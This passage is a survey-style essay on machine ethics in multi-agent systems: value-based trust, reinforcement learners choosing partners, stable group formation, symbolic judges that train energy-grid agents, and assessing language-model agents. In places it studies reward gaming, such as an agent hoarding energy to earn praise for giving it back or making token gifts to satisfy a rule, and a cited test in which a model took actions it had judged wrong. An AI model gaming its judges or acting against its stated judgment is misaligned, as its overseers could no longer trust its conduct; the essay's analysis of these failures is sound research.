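An agent that delegates a task has to decide who should do it. It might choose a partner that shares its ethics, one that has behaved well by its ethics, or one whose behaviour it can predict. These reasons can recommend different partners. Suppose a fund with an environmental policy wants another trader to invest some of its money, and three traders are available:

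| Trader | Ethics | Past purchases that conform to the fund's ethics | What the fund can forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Same as the fund's, but applied with a faulty list of nuclear companies | 60% | Little, because it does not know where the list is wrong |
| Second | Unknown | 90% | That about one purchase in ten will break its policy, but not which one |
| Third | None; it buys whatever is rising | 50% | Every purchase |

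The first trader would be a good choice for a new market if the fund gave it a correct list, because it would apply the fund's policy to companies new to both of them. The second is the safest for routine purchases like those in its record. But the third could be the best of all if the fund can hand over money only when the rising shares are green, because every purchase will then conform to the fund's policy.

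Image-based trust covers only the second reason, a good record. An agent's predictability can also depend on the situation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in a prisoner's dilemma and in a public goods game, where members of a group decide whether to contribute to a shared benefit. It reports that the moral scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet varied little in the public goods game and more in the prisoner's dilemma, while DeepSeek-R1's scores showed the opposite pattern.

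### Trust as a count of shared values

Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, start from the first reason. They argue that a record is of little help in an unfamiliar situation, and that knowing the other agent's values can help instead. Their general formula combines the two:

`trust = α × (trust from reliability) + β × (trust from knowledge)`

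The weights α and β set how much each part counts. Chhogyal and colleagues concentrate on the second part, which they calculate from values:

`value-based trust of A in B = (values A and B share) − (A's values that conflict with B's)`

The calculation includes only values relevant to the task. Suppose the fund values honesty, renewable energy, caution and thrift, while a broker values honesty, renewable energy, boldness, quick profit and secrecy. Boldness and quick profit both conflict with caution. The agents share two values, and one of the fund's values conflicts with the broker's, so the fund's trust in the broker is 2 − 1 = 1, as in the paper's example, which uses letters for the values. Two of the broker's values conflict with the fund's, so the broker's trust in the fund is 2 − 2 = 0.

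The calculation is harder when the broker has to hire someone else for part of the task. Suppose it needs a dealer, and the only one available values honesty, boldness and openness, the last of which conflicts with secrecy. Chhogyal and colleagues let the broker assess the dealer *cautiously*, counting only values that all three agents share, or *boldly*, counting values that the dealer shares with either the broker or the fund. The broker could also ignore the fund's values.

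| Method | Shared values | Values in conflict with the dealer's | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Honesty | Caution, secrecy | −1 |
| Bold | Honesty, boldness | Caution, secrecy | 0 |
| Ignoring the fund | Honesty, boldness | Secrecy | 1 |

A broker that considered only its own values would find this dealer fairly suitable, although the dealer's boldness conflicts with the fund's caution. Even the bold method can favour the broker's values over the fund's. To correct this, Chhogyal and colleagues suggest subtracting from the score the difference between the number of values the dealer shares with the broker and the number it shares with the fund. This dealer shares two with the broker and one with the fund, so its bold score would fall from 0 to −1.

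The score does not depend on how important each value is to an agent. Suppose the fund ranks renewable energy first, honesty second and thrift third. One broker has the same ranking and another has the reverse. Both get a score of 3, although the second would sacrifice renewable energy to save a small fee. Chhogyal and colleagues mention a possible extension using Kendall's tau distance, which counts the pairs of values that two agents rank in opposite order. The distance from the fund's ranking is 0 for the first broker and 3 for the second. Chhogyal and colleagues do not specify how to combine the distance with the score, but subtracting it would leave the first broker at 3 and reduce the second to 0.

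The model also assumes that agents can see one another's values and that an action advances every value the agent associates with it. The second assumption is false for the trader with the faulty list, which would get the highest possible score from the fund even though 40% of its purchases violate the policy they share. Chhogyal and colleagues prove several properties of their scores but do not test whether agents that use the scores find better partners.

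### Sixteen agents that learn whom to choose

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) ran an experiment on how agents that learn from rewards choose partners. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player therefore always earns more in a single game by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

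Tennant and colleagues gave each type of agent a different reward to maximise. Four pro-social types come from their 2023 study, in which agents learned in pairs across three games. The 2024 study adds an anti-social counterpart for each and includes selfish agents, whose reward is their own points. The table lists the reward for each outcome.

| Type | Both cooperate | Only the partner defects | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
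|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 | −5* | −5* |
| Equality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-utilitarian | −6 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Malicious deontological | 0 | 0 | 5* | 5* |
| Inequality | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Aggression | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

\* Only if the partner cooperated in its previous move; otherwise 0.

The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. The equality reward is 1 minus the difference between their points as a fraction of that sum. The deontological agent has a norm against defecting on a partner that has just cooperated.

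None of these rewards depends on whether the partner has the same ethics, but some give an agent a reason to prefer partners that behave in certain ways. A utilitarian does best with a cooperator. An equality agent needs a partner whose move it can anticipate, because it gets the full reward whenever their moves match. A kindness agent gets the same reward for cooperating with any partner, so its ethics gives it no reason to avoid one that exploits it.

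Each of the 16 agents in a population chooses a partner once per round, as follows:

1. The agent sees the last move of each of the other fifteen agents and chooses one of them.
2. The pair plays one game. Each player sees the other's last move before choosing its own.
3. After all 16 games, every agent updates two neural networks, one for choosing partners and one for playing. Both learn from the same reward.

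An agent that several others choose plays several games in a round. Agents choose a partner at random 10% of the time and a move at random 5% of the time, so they keep trying alternatives. They do not judge one another in the French sense, since they have no explicit rules and see only the others' latest moves.

Tennant and colleagues compared nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the other eight types. They ran every population for 30,000 rounds and averaged the results over 20 runs.

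### Why the deontological agents chose defectors

In the population with a deontological majority, the deontological agents learned to cooperate almost all the time, but only about 60% of all moves were cooperative. Although the deontological agents could choose from seven others of their own type, they mostly chose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which defected against them.

Tennant and colleagues explain this by the wording of the norm. An agent can break it only by defecting on a partner that has just cooperated, so the safest partner is one that defects, though the advantage is small. Once a deontological agent has learned to cooperate, it defects only by accident, in half of its random moves, or 2.5% of the time. These accidents reduce its reward by an average of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 per game with a partner that always cooperates, and not at all with one that always defects.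 The agent gives up about 3 points in the game to avoid this expected penalty because its reward does not include those points.

The deontological agents earned the fewest points of any type, while the anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents earned especially many in this population. But the deontological agents did well by their own reward when they were in the majority. A programmer who checked only whether they obeyed their norm would find almost nothing wrong. To keep other agents from exploiting them, the programmer could add a second norm against choosing partners that have defected, or include the agent's own points in its reward.

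The other types chose differently:

- The anti-utilitarian agent avoided the deontological majority and tended to choose the aggressive agent, because two defectors produce the lowest total.
- In the population with a malicious deontological majority, the deontological and kindness agents were popular. A malicious agent gets its reward by defecting on a partner that has just cooperated.
- In the selfish majority's population, utilitarian and inequality agents were relatively popular as well as the agents that were easy to exploit. Tennant and colleagues think this is because both had learned to cooperate with a defector.

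Agents still chose selfish partners fairly often, even though those partners often defected. The malicious deontological and aggressive agents did not, and the malicious one learned to avoid selfish partners so that it could exploit cooperators. An earlier study by Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi found that partner choice could lead an entirely selfish population to cooperate, since selfish agents prefer cooperative partners, which gives each of them a reason to appear cooperative. That incentive is weaker when some agents prefer defectors or have no preference.

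### Who changed the selfish agents' conduct

Populations with utilitarian or kindness majorities cooperated the most, about 70% of the time by the end, and those with an anti-utilitarian majority cooperated the least. But the most cooperative populations did not influence selfish agents the most. A selfish agent learned to cooperate nearly 40% of the time among equality agents. Among utilitarians, it cooperated only about 10% of the time in the second half of training, and in most other populations it cooperated even less.

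The equality agents cooperated about 40% of the time, and Tennant and colleagues attribute the selfish agent's behaviour to this. The equality reward may explain the effect, because it encourages a partner to match the selfish agent's move. When the partner succeeds, the selfish agent earns 1 point for defecting and 3 for cooperating. With a partner that always cooperates, it earns 4 points for defecting, so it has no reason to stop defecting.

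The population with an equality majority, however, cooperated less overall than those with other pro-social majorities, because the equality reward is the same whether two agents both defect or both cooperate. Its members' points were the most equal of any population, but that equality came about as often from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation. Equality agents seem to be the best partners for making one selfish agent behave better, but utilitarian or kindness agents are better for achieving the highest total points.

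The experiment covers only one game, and each agent keeps the same reward throughout. Tennant and colleagues call this setup a stark simplification of reality. But the experiment does show that an agent can act exactly as its reward encourages and still choose partners in a way that defeats the apparent purpose of its ethics.

### Groups that every member can accept

Partners may also have to form groups, and agents with different ethics may disagree about when a group is acceptable. In their 2018 report, Boissier and colleagues studied this with *hedonic games*, in which each agent ranks the groups it could belong to, including being alone. A solution divides all the agents into groups that are stable, meaning that no agent wants to leave and is able to. Researchers usually apply one test of stability to everyone. Boissier and colleagues let each agent have its own, and examine eight tests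 in all. Four of them are:

- *Individual rationality*: the agent likes its group at least as much as being alone.
- *Nash stability*: the agent would not rather be alone or join another existing group.
- *Individual contractual stability*: the agent has no move that it prefers and that the members of both its new group and its old one would accept.
- *Pareto optimality*: no other division suits the agent better without making someone else worse off.

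A division is *consensually stable* if it passes every agent's own test. In an example from the report, agents A, B and C have these preferences and tests:

| Agent | Groups from best to worst | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A | AB, A alone, ABC, AC | Nash stability |
| B | BC, ABC, AB, B alone | Individual rationality |
| C | BC, ABC, C alone, AC | Pareto optimality |

There are five ways to divide three agents:

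| Division | A's test | B's test | C's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | Fails: A would rather be alone | Passes | Fails: A alone with B and C together suits everyone better |
| A alone, B and C together | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A and C together, B alone | Fails: A would rather be alone | Passes | Fails: separating A and C suits both better |
| A and B together, C alone | Passes | Passes | Passes |
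| All alone | Fails: A would rather join B | Passes | Fails: joining B suits both and costs A nothing |

Two divisions are therefore consensually stable. B accepts all five divisions because being alone is its worst outcome. C would rather be in a group with B, but it accepts being alone while A and B are together because every division it prefers is worse for A. If C used Nash stability instead, it would want to join A and B, and this division would no longer be consensually stable.

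Boissier and colleagues tested how often consensually stable divisions exist by generating 1,000 games for each number of agents from three to seven, with random preferences and tests. About 80% of the games with three agents had at least one, but only about 40% of those with seven did. Requiring Nash stability from everyone made stable divisions much rarer. Games with seven agents had an average of only 0.054 Nash-stable divisions, so at most about 5% of those games had any.

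In a second model, each agent ranks several tests and can fall back on a less preferred one. Boissier and colleagues call each step down the ranking a concession, and look for the division into groups that minimizes the most concessions any one agent makes. Of 10,000 random games with five agents, about 60% needed no concession and another 31% needed a single concession from one agent. In about 98%, at most two agents had to concede, each only once. If every agent will accept individual rationality as a last resort, a solution always exists, because they can all stay alone.

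These figures come from random games, so they don't predict how often real agents would reach agreement. Agents with similar ethics may have similar preferences about groups, or they may all want the same popular partner.

A consensually stable division can also leave every agent worse off than a different division would. In a second example from the report, two agents are together and the third is alone, although all three would prefer to be in one group. The first agent doesn't prefer any move it could make on its own. The second would rather leave but won't without the first agent's consent. The third accepts any group that is no worse than being alone, so it doesn't ask to join. The division therefore passes all three tests, and no agent proposes forming a single group.

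### Values as rules for leaving a group

Boissier and colleagues link these tests to character traits. They describe Nash stability as a kind of individualism, because the agent considers only its own preferences, and individual contractual stability as a kind of politeness, because the agent moves only if the others agree. They then divide the tests into conditions that a proposed *deviation*, or change of group, may have to meet. For example, the agent may have to prefer the new group to its present one, or everyone else in the new group may have to prefer the change too.

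Boissier and colleagues combine such conditions into new standards for the values of liberty, altruism and hedonism. Each agent can apply its own standards. The values therefore affect which changes of group an agent wants, whereas in the ethical judgment process they help determine which actions are moral.

The model takes an agent's preferences among groups as an input and doesn't explain them, so an agent with considerate rules for leaving could still prefer partners that harm outsiders. A programmer could derive the preferences from images of the other agents or from a count of shared values. Trust would then help determine whom an agent wants to join, while the standard would determine when it may leave.

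### The case for and against like-minded partners

The prisoner's dilemma gives a good argument for choosing partners with the same ethics. Suppose eight kind agents always cooperate, eight aggressive agents always defect, and all sixteen pair up at random. A kind agent scores 3 with each of its seven possible kind partners and 0 with each of the eight aggressive ones, so it averages 7/15 × 3 = 1.4 points. An aggressive agent scores 4 with a kind partner and 1 with another aggressive agent, so it averages 8/15 × 4 + 7/15 × 1 = 2.6. If each type pairs only with itself, kind agents average 3 and aggressive agents average 1.

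Like-minded pairing therefore protects unconditional cooperators from exploitation. It would also have helped the deontological agents, which earned almost nothing from the defectors they preferred and would have earned about 3 points per game by choosing one another. But in this example, separating the agents only changes who gets the points, not the total. The average over all sixteen agents is 2 points whether they mix or separate, because a mixed pair earns 4 points between them, halfway between the 6 that two cooperators earn and the 2 that two defectors earn.

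To increase the total, some agents have to change their conduct, and they may not do so if agents with different moral theories avoid each other. If the equality agents had refused to play with the selfish agent, they could not have influenced it. It would have had to choose among the remaining types, most of which gave it little reason to cooperate. A group that excludes every agent with a different moral theory protects its members but leaves the excluded agents to learn from one another.

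An agent can avoid some exploitation without requiring a partner to share its ethics. A kind agent could choose partners that have cooperated consistently, whatever their reasons, including a selfish agent that cooperates to attract partners. But the selfish agent might defect once the kind agent chooses it. The agents in the experiment could see only one recent move, which is weak protection against that. A longer record would be better, and knowing the partner's values would help the kind agent anticipate what the partner might do when the stakes change.

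Differences between agents can also be useful. Tennant and colleagues cite work by McKee and colleagues in which agents trained in diverse populations learned policies that performed particularly well and generalised better. Populations made up only of altruists earned more in total, but their earnings were less equal. Non-moral differences can help too. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) finds that a population of purely selfish learners can avoid permanent defection if its members learn at different speeds. Randomness in learning can have a similar effect. A group that selected members for similarity in every respect might lose such benefits without noticing, because they are not part of any member's moral theory.

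Agents with different values can also make exchanges that agents with identical values cannot, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls *moral trade*. Suppose one fund objects strongly to nuclear power and slightly to animal testing, another has the opposite priorities, and each buys some shares that the other strongly objects to. The first could agree to stop buying shares in companies that test on animals if the second stops buying nuclear shares. If each fund cares more about what the other gives up than about any profit it loses itself, both are better off by their own standards. Agents that choose partners only by shared values would be less likely to make such an agreement, because two funds with opposite priorities would rank each other low.

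## Judging agents that train other agents

In the partner-choice experiment, a fixed formula set each learning agent's reward. A judging agent can replace that formula. It assesses what the learner has just done, and a program turns its verdict into the reward. Here the judge uses its verdicts to train the learner, not to decide how to act or whom to trust.

Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, built a system of this kind for sharing electricity among buildings. Later slides, *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*, explain why: "We do not know the correct action, but we can judge an action". Nobody can list the right amount of energy for every building to use, store and trade at every hour of the year, but a designer can more easily say what was wrong with a particular choice. In reinforcement learning,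 a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn more reward, so judging its actions after it takes them is enough to train it.

### One judge for each value

Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2023), in *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d’agents juges symboliques*, describe the system in more detail. It simulates a small local grid with its own power source and a link to the national grid. A learning agent manages each building, which has a battery and can trade energy. Four judges assess every learner, each by a single value:

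| Value | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Security of supply | An action that lets a building improve its comfort is moral |
| Affordability | An action that costs too much for the user's budget is immoral |
| Inclusiveness | An action that makes comfort more equal between buildings is moral |
| Environmental sustainability | An action that limits exchanges with the national grid is moral |

A building's comfort depends on the share of its energy needs that is met. A household that gets 80% of the energy it needs has a comfort of 0.99, but a school that gets the same share has only 0.89. Chaput and colleagues set the supply so that there is usually too little energy to meet every building's needs. A building that takes all it needs leaves others short, while one that takes less loses comfort. If it buys the difference from the national grid, it goes against sustainability and perhaps its budget.

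The learners use an algorithm called Q-DSOM, which chooses an action in three steps:

1. The learner observes eleven numbers, such as the hour, the energy available and its battery level. It compares them with a stored map of typical situations and picks the closest.
2. It looks up that situation in a table, which holds an estimate of the long-run reward for each of a limited set of actions, and chooses an action.
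3. A second map converts the choice into six amounts: energy to consume from the local grid, consume from the battery, store, give, buy and sell. The learner adds some random noise to these, so that it keeps trying variations.

When the reward r arrives, the learner corrects its estimate Q for action a in situation s:

`Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′,a′)]`

Here s′ is the next situation and a′ ranges over the actions the learner could take there. The number α sets how fast old estimates change, and γ sets how much later rewards count. A learner can therefore accept a poor reward now for a better one later, for instance by storing energy before a shortage.

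The judges are cut-down versions of the agents that run the ethical judgment process. They keep the value supports and moral rules and drop the rest, including the ethical principles and their ranking. A judge therefore has a theory of the good for one value and no theory of the right. It sees the same observations as the learner and labels each of the six amounts moral, immoral or neutral. The program turns the labels into a score:

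`score from one judge = moral / (moral + immoral)`

If all the labels are neutral, the score is 0.5. The learner's reward is the average of the judges' scores. Averaging resolves conflicts between the judges, as a ranking of principles resolves conflicts in the Robin Hood case.

### Two judges who disagree

Suppose a household buys 500 W from the national grid, sells 200 W back and gives 50 W to its neighbours. This odd combination is possible because a learner sets all six amounts at once. The other three amounts are zero, and both judges are neutral about them.

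| Part of the action | Supply judge | Environment judge |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 500 W | Moral | Immoral |
| Sells 200 W | Neutral | Immoral |
| Gives 50 W | Neutral | Moral |
| Score | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

The reward is (1 + 0.33) / 2 = 0.67. The pattern of verdicts and the result match a worked example in Chaput's doctoral thesis, *Chapter 5 Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*.

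The learner receives only the 0.67, and would have received the same number if each judge had approved of two parts of the action and objected to one. It therefore can't tell whether the judges disagree about buying energy or both have mild reservations. Chaput concedes in the thesis that averaging settles dilemmas in advance and prevents the learner from even recognising them.

Counting labels also hides how much energy is involved. One of the thesis's sample rules for the environment judge treats any purchase above 100 W as immoral, so buying 101 W and buying 2,000 W get the same label. A rule in the French article counts any gift above zero as support for sustainability. Without the gift, the household in the example would get 0 from the environment judge and a reward of 0.5. Giving away a single watt would raise the reward to 0.67.

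Weights would let some judges count for more than others, but Chaput and colleagues doubt that fixed weights are enough. If a hospital is desperately short of energy, its comfort should take priority over the rule against buying from the national grid, but at other times the rule should come first. They suggest letting the judges argue, or adding a *meta-judge* that sets the reward based on all their judgments. The thesis proposes giving the meta-judge ethical principles, which would restore the theory of the right that the simplified judges lost.

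### Adding and removing judges

Chaput and colleagues ran each set of simulations 20 times for 10,000 steps. The small grid had 20 households, five offices and a school, and the medium one had 80 households, 19 offices and a school. The researchers compared seven arrangements of judges: all four throughout, each judge alone as a baseline, judges joining one at a time, and judges leaving one at a time. Grid size did not significantly affect the average reward.

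With all four judges active, the average reward rose for most of the simulation and then fell near the end, largely because of inclusiveness. Chaput and colleagues could not tell whether the algorithm or the rules caused this, but they noted that inclusiveness had the most rules. When judges joined one at a time, the learners still learned sustainability and did slightly better on inclusiveness.

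The thesis reports ten runs of each scenario. In its joining scenario, the affordability judge was active from the start, the environment judge joined at step 2,000, the inclusiveness judge at 4,000 and the supply judge at 6,000. If the runs in the article followed the same timetable, learners had less time under the inclusiveness judge, and the late fall may not have had time to appear. Introducing the judges gradually may also help in itself, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

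In the leaving scenario, judges dropped out at the same steps until only the affordability judge remained. Chaput and colleagues count this as evidence that learners can adapt to the removal of rules. A high final reward would prove little, because learners trained by the affordability judge alone scored nearly 1. Neither account reports whether the buildings still treated one another fairly after the inclusiveness judge had left, which would be more informative.

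With a single judge, learners trained only on inclusiveness scored about 0.5, which the thesis presents as partial learning of a harder value. But a judge also gives 0.5 to an action it is neutral about, so without a comparison with agents that act at random, the score doesn't show how much they learned.

### Arguments for and against an action

In *AJAR* (2023), Benoît Alcaraz, Boissier, Chaput and Christopher Leturc replaced the judges' rules with arguments. Each judge still represents one value but now holds a graph whose nodes are arguments. Some arguments support the action being moral, some oppose it, and some do neither. An arrow from one argument to another means that the first attacks the second.

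Suppose the inclusiveness judge has these four arguments:

- **Gave**: the agent gave energy to others. This counts for the action.
- **Hoarded**: the agent stored a lot of energy at the previous step. This counts neither way, but attacks Gave.
- **Short**: the agent had been short of energy for several steps. This also counts neither way, but attacks Hoarded.
- **Excess**: the agent consumed over 20% more than the average. This counts against the action.

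The judge first removes any argument that is false in the current situation, together with its attacks. It then accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this with the arguments that remain. The accepted arguments form the *grounded extension*, which is unique, so the judge never has to choose between rival sets. Finally, the judge counts the accepted arguments for and against the action and converts the counts into a score.

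The thesis tests five ways of doing this. The simple formula is the share of accepted arguments that favour the action, or 0.5 if there are none on either side. The offset formula is:

`score = min(1, (1 + for) / (1 + against))`

| True arguments | Accepted arguments | For | Against | Simple score | Offset score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave | Gave | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gave, Hoarded | Hoarded | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
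| Gave, Hoarded, Short | Short, Gave | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gave, Hoarded, Excess | Hoarded, Excess | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second row addresses a loophole, which the thesis illustrates with an invented case. An agent takes energy from everyone at one step so it can earn praise for generosity by giving some back at the next. Its rewards might run 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, and a person couldn't tell why from those numbers alone. The record of active arguments shows the cause, and the designer can add the argument Hoarded to cancel the credit for giving. In the third row, Short attacks Hoarded, which restores the credit of an agent that had a good reason to fill its battery.

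The repair works only with some reward formulas. Under the simple formula, Hoarded halves the reward, but under the offset formula the hoarder still gets 1, because when there is no argument against the action, losing the only argument in favour makes no difference. The designer would have to make Hoarded itself count against the action. A judge also needs a record of earlier steps to detect hoarding, and the version in the thesis kept very little history.

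AJAR handles conflicts within a value better than conflicts between values. Since each value has its own graph, an argument about the environment can't attack one about comfort. Separate graphs make it easy to add or remove a value, but the program still has to merge the judges' scores. Besides averaging, the thesis tests taking the lowest score, so that a learner can't make up for neglecting one value by doing well on the others. Under the lowest-score method, the household that bought, sold and gave energy would get 0.33 instead of 0.67.

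Taking the minimum causes trouble if a badly designed graph never gives more than 0.2, because the learner then gets no sign of progress on anything else. Chaput instead picks one judge's score at random, with a probability proportional to how far the score falls short of 1. For scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the probabilities are 75%, 17% and 8%. The learner still gets most of its feedback on its worst value, but it sometimes gets feedback on the others.

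Learners trained with AJAR scored above 0.9 for every formula, every way of merging scores and every scenario. These scores can't be fairly compared with the 0.5 for inclusiveness under the logical rules, because each method is scored by its own rewards. Three formulas gave slightly higher scores, but one of them, the offset formula, never gives less than the simple formula for the same accepted arguments. A fair comparison would apply one measure to both methods, such as how equal the buildings' comfort was or how much energy they bought from the national grid.

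AJAR's judges could see the whole grid and compare a building with the average, while the earlier judges saw only what the learner saw. More data can make judgments more accurate but give users less privacy. The thesis predicts that non-specialists will find graphs easier to read than rules, but it did not test this with them.

### Leaving the conflict to the learner

A learning agent can recognise and respond to a disagreement between its judges only if it receives their scores separately. For this reason, the last part of Chaput's thesis, which he sums up in *Chapter 7 Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, no longer merges the scores. In the earlier example, the household's agent would receive 1 from the supply judge and 0.33 from the environment judge. It could then identify the conflict and settle it according to its user's preferences, which might favour comfort in winter and sustainability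 in summer. The thesis leaves open whether users should be allowed to set preferences that make their agent ignore a value altogether.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains an agent on several rewards at once. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, found its ethical side underexplored. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes a framework that treats every norm as a separate objective. Its predecessor penalized each violation, and designers had to find workable penalties by trial and error, which was especially awkward when norms conflicted. They also had to retrain the agent whenever a norm changed. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, combine principles from moral philosophy instead of values,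 so that agents learn to consider others' well-being as well as their own needs.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) presents a single-learner version of AJAR in which the learner still receives one combined reward from all its judges. *Vers l'explication du comportement d'agents IA éthiquement alignés* (Chaput, 2026) introduces a project for 2026 and 2027 on using arguments to build and explain reward functions. Human designers, who need not be experts in artificial intelligence, supply the moral values that agents learn from these rewards.

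### An ethics or a habit of pleasing the judges

After training, a learner in the energy grid has two maps and a table of expected rewards, none of which represents comfort, fairness or the environment as a value. Only the judges contain explicit ethics, and the learner could not use what it has learned to judge another agent or to justify its own conduct. Chaput and colleagues accept that an artificial agent is not a full ethical agent. By "ethical behaviour" they mean actions that a human would consider moral.

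A habit may be all the owner of a building needs, provided that it serves the value the judges are meant to promote and doesn't just win their approval. High rewards can't show whether it does, because they come from the judges' verdicts. A tester could stop the learning, switch off the judges and put the agent in situations where it could satisfy their rules without serving the value. For example, one rule rewards any gift of energy above zero. An agent that has learned only to satisfy this rule has no reason to give more than a token amount, but one whose habits serve the neighbourhood should give more when the local grid is short of energy and its own battery is full. The tester would measure how much energy reached the neighbours, not the number of gifts.

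The judges can be tested too. In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024), agents offer evidence to a judge that predicts which of two actions people preferred. This evidence raised the judge's accuracy from 65% to nearly 90%. The researchers then trained other agents to argue for the wrong action. The two more robust kinds of agent still kept the judge's accuracy at about 85% against these opponents. A judge that opponents could easily mislead would train other agents poorly, since a learner might find the same weaknesses by trial and error.

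Language models show a similar gap between a judge's verdict and the quality of what is judged. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on models that were rewarded for good moral arguments in a tournament they judged themselves. The researchers tested the models' moral judgment on separate benchmarks and concluded that training can improve consistency without improving the judgment that consistency is supposed to indicate.

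Removing a judge while learning continues would instead test whether the learner has any commitment of its own. If it stops sharing energy once nobody rewards sharing, it was following the reward. But Chaput and colleagues want their learners to adapt when society's ethics changes. A learner that works as they intend will fail this test, because an agent that follows every change of judges can't also keep a value that its judges have dropped.

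Other researchers have the judge teach reasons as well as rewards. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), a moral judge that detects a violation tells the agent which obligation it should have fulfilled and why. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes how the agent uses this feedback to revise an explicit theory of reasons. In one example, the judge teaches it that hurrying to pull people out of the water takes priority over making sure it pushes nobody off a bridge. A tester could correct such an agent in one case and see whether its conduct changes in others where the same reasons apply. An agent that passed would have something much closer to an ethics in the French sense than a table of expected rewards is. It would still depend on the judge, because it is meant to adopt the opposite priority if the judge later teaches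 that.

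## How language-model agents judge one another

The learners in the energy grid could not give reasons for their conduct. A language model also acquires its conduct in training, but because it learns from and produces text, an agent built on one can name its values, explain what it did and comment on what another agent did. If the seller of EDF shares were such an agent, the fund's agent could ask why it sold. The seller would probably give a fluent explanation about nuclear power, though that explanation might have little to do with what produced the order.

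### What a judge can read off a language model

Unlike a French agent, a language model has no separate entries for beliefs, desires, values, rules and principles that a judge could copy. With its owner's permission, a judge can still inspect some of what guides it, mainly the written instructions it starts with and the messages and documents it has received.

| Judge's input | What the judge can read | What the model only claims, or the judge has to infer |
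|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the situation | Messages and documents the model received | How the model interprets them |
| Desires | Goals in its instructions | Tendencies left by training |
| Values and moral rules | Any that its instructions assign | Those it learned |
| Principles and their ranking | Any that its instructions state | Nearly everything else |
| Reasons for an action | Nothing directly | Its own explanation |

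Researchers who can inspect a model's internals can judge it somewhat better. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that recovered broad moral concerns from a model's internal activations with a simple linear test. But a trading agent can't see the activations of an unfamiliar agent it meets in a market. The paper also cites evidence that models' concrete judgments depart from the principles they state, and that their justifications shift with the apparent identity of the person asking.

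An agent's ranking of its principles is harder to recover. The French judgment function needs this ranking to be consistent, so that an agent that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests models for this consistency, using the probabilities they assign to the next word instead of their written answers. The researchers had to exclude Claude, which does not reveal those probabilities, and to run the other models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without step-by-step reasoning. This method therefore cannot show how an agent ranks its values when it reasons step by step.

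A model's explanations can also appeal to different values. In examples from *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a model approves of one decision because it gives people equal access to the internet and educational resources. In another answer, it concedes that funding busy library branches could be justifiable because more people benefit, but then calls serving every branch more equitable. A judge that read only one of these answers could easily be mistaken about how the model ranks equality and total benefit.

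A model may also act against a judgment it has stated. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tests this in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 136 scenarios that give it an incentive to do something wrong. The model took the action it had judged wrong in 19% of cases. It still did so in 10% of cases when the researchers removed the incentive, and in 58% when an operator explicitly ordered the action. The researchers had selected the scenarios based on the model's behaviour in them, so 19% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The uncertainty ranges for 19% and 10% also overlap. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between judgment and behaviour widens sharply once models work as autonomous agents.

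Language models may judge a person's character much as people do, yet attribute different motives to that person. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), models and people judged the character of someone who either reported wrongdoing or kept silent. Their average ratings rose and fell together across the conditions, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 in one comparison. But the models attributed altruistic motives more strongly than people did, by 1.13 points on average, and competitive motives less strongly, by 1.07. The character ratings alone would not have shown this disagreement about motives.

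### Trust between agents with assigned values

Experimenters can use a prompt to assign an agent a particular value. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro, 2025) uses this method to test whether agents with similar values trust each other more. The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones, such as hedonism and conformity, opposite each other.

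Sakamoto and colleagues began by checking how well a prompt could give a model a particular value. They told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to answer a 40-item questionnaire as a person who attached extreme importance to one value, such as power. A model's score was its average answer on items about the assigned value minus its average on the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini reached 0.82 in English with the best prompt, while the other two got no higher than 0.68, so the team used Gemini for the main experiment.

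In each conversation, two agents spent ten turns discussing either their hobbies or what to prioritise in a house they would share. Each then rated, from 1 to 5, how far it could trust the other, rely on it and entrust things to it. The 55 pairs covered every combination of the ten values, and each pair discussed each topic ten times. The table gives the average trust ratings.

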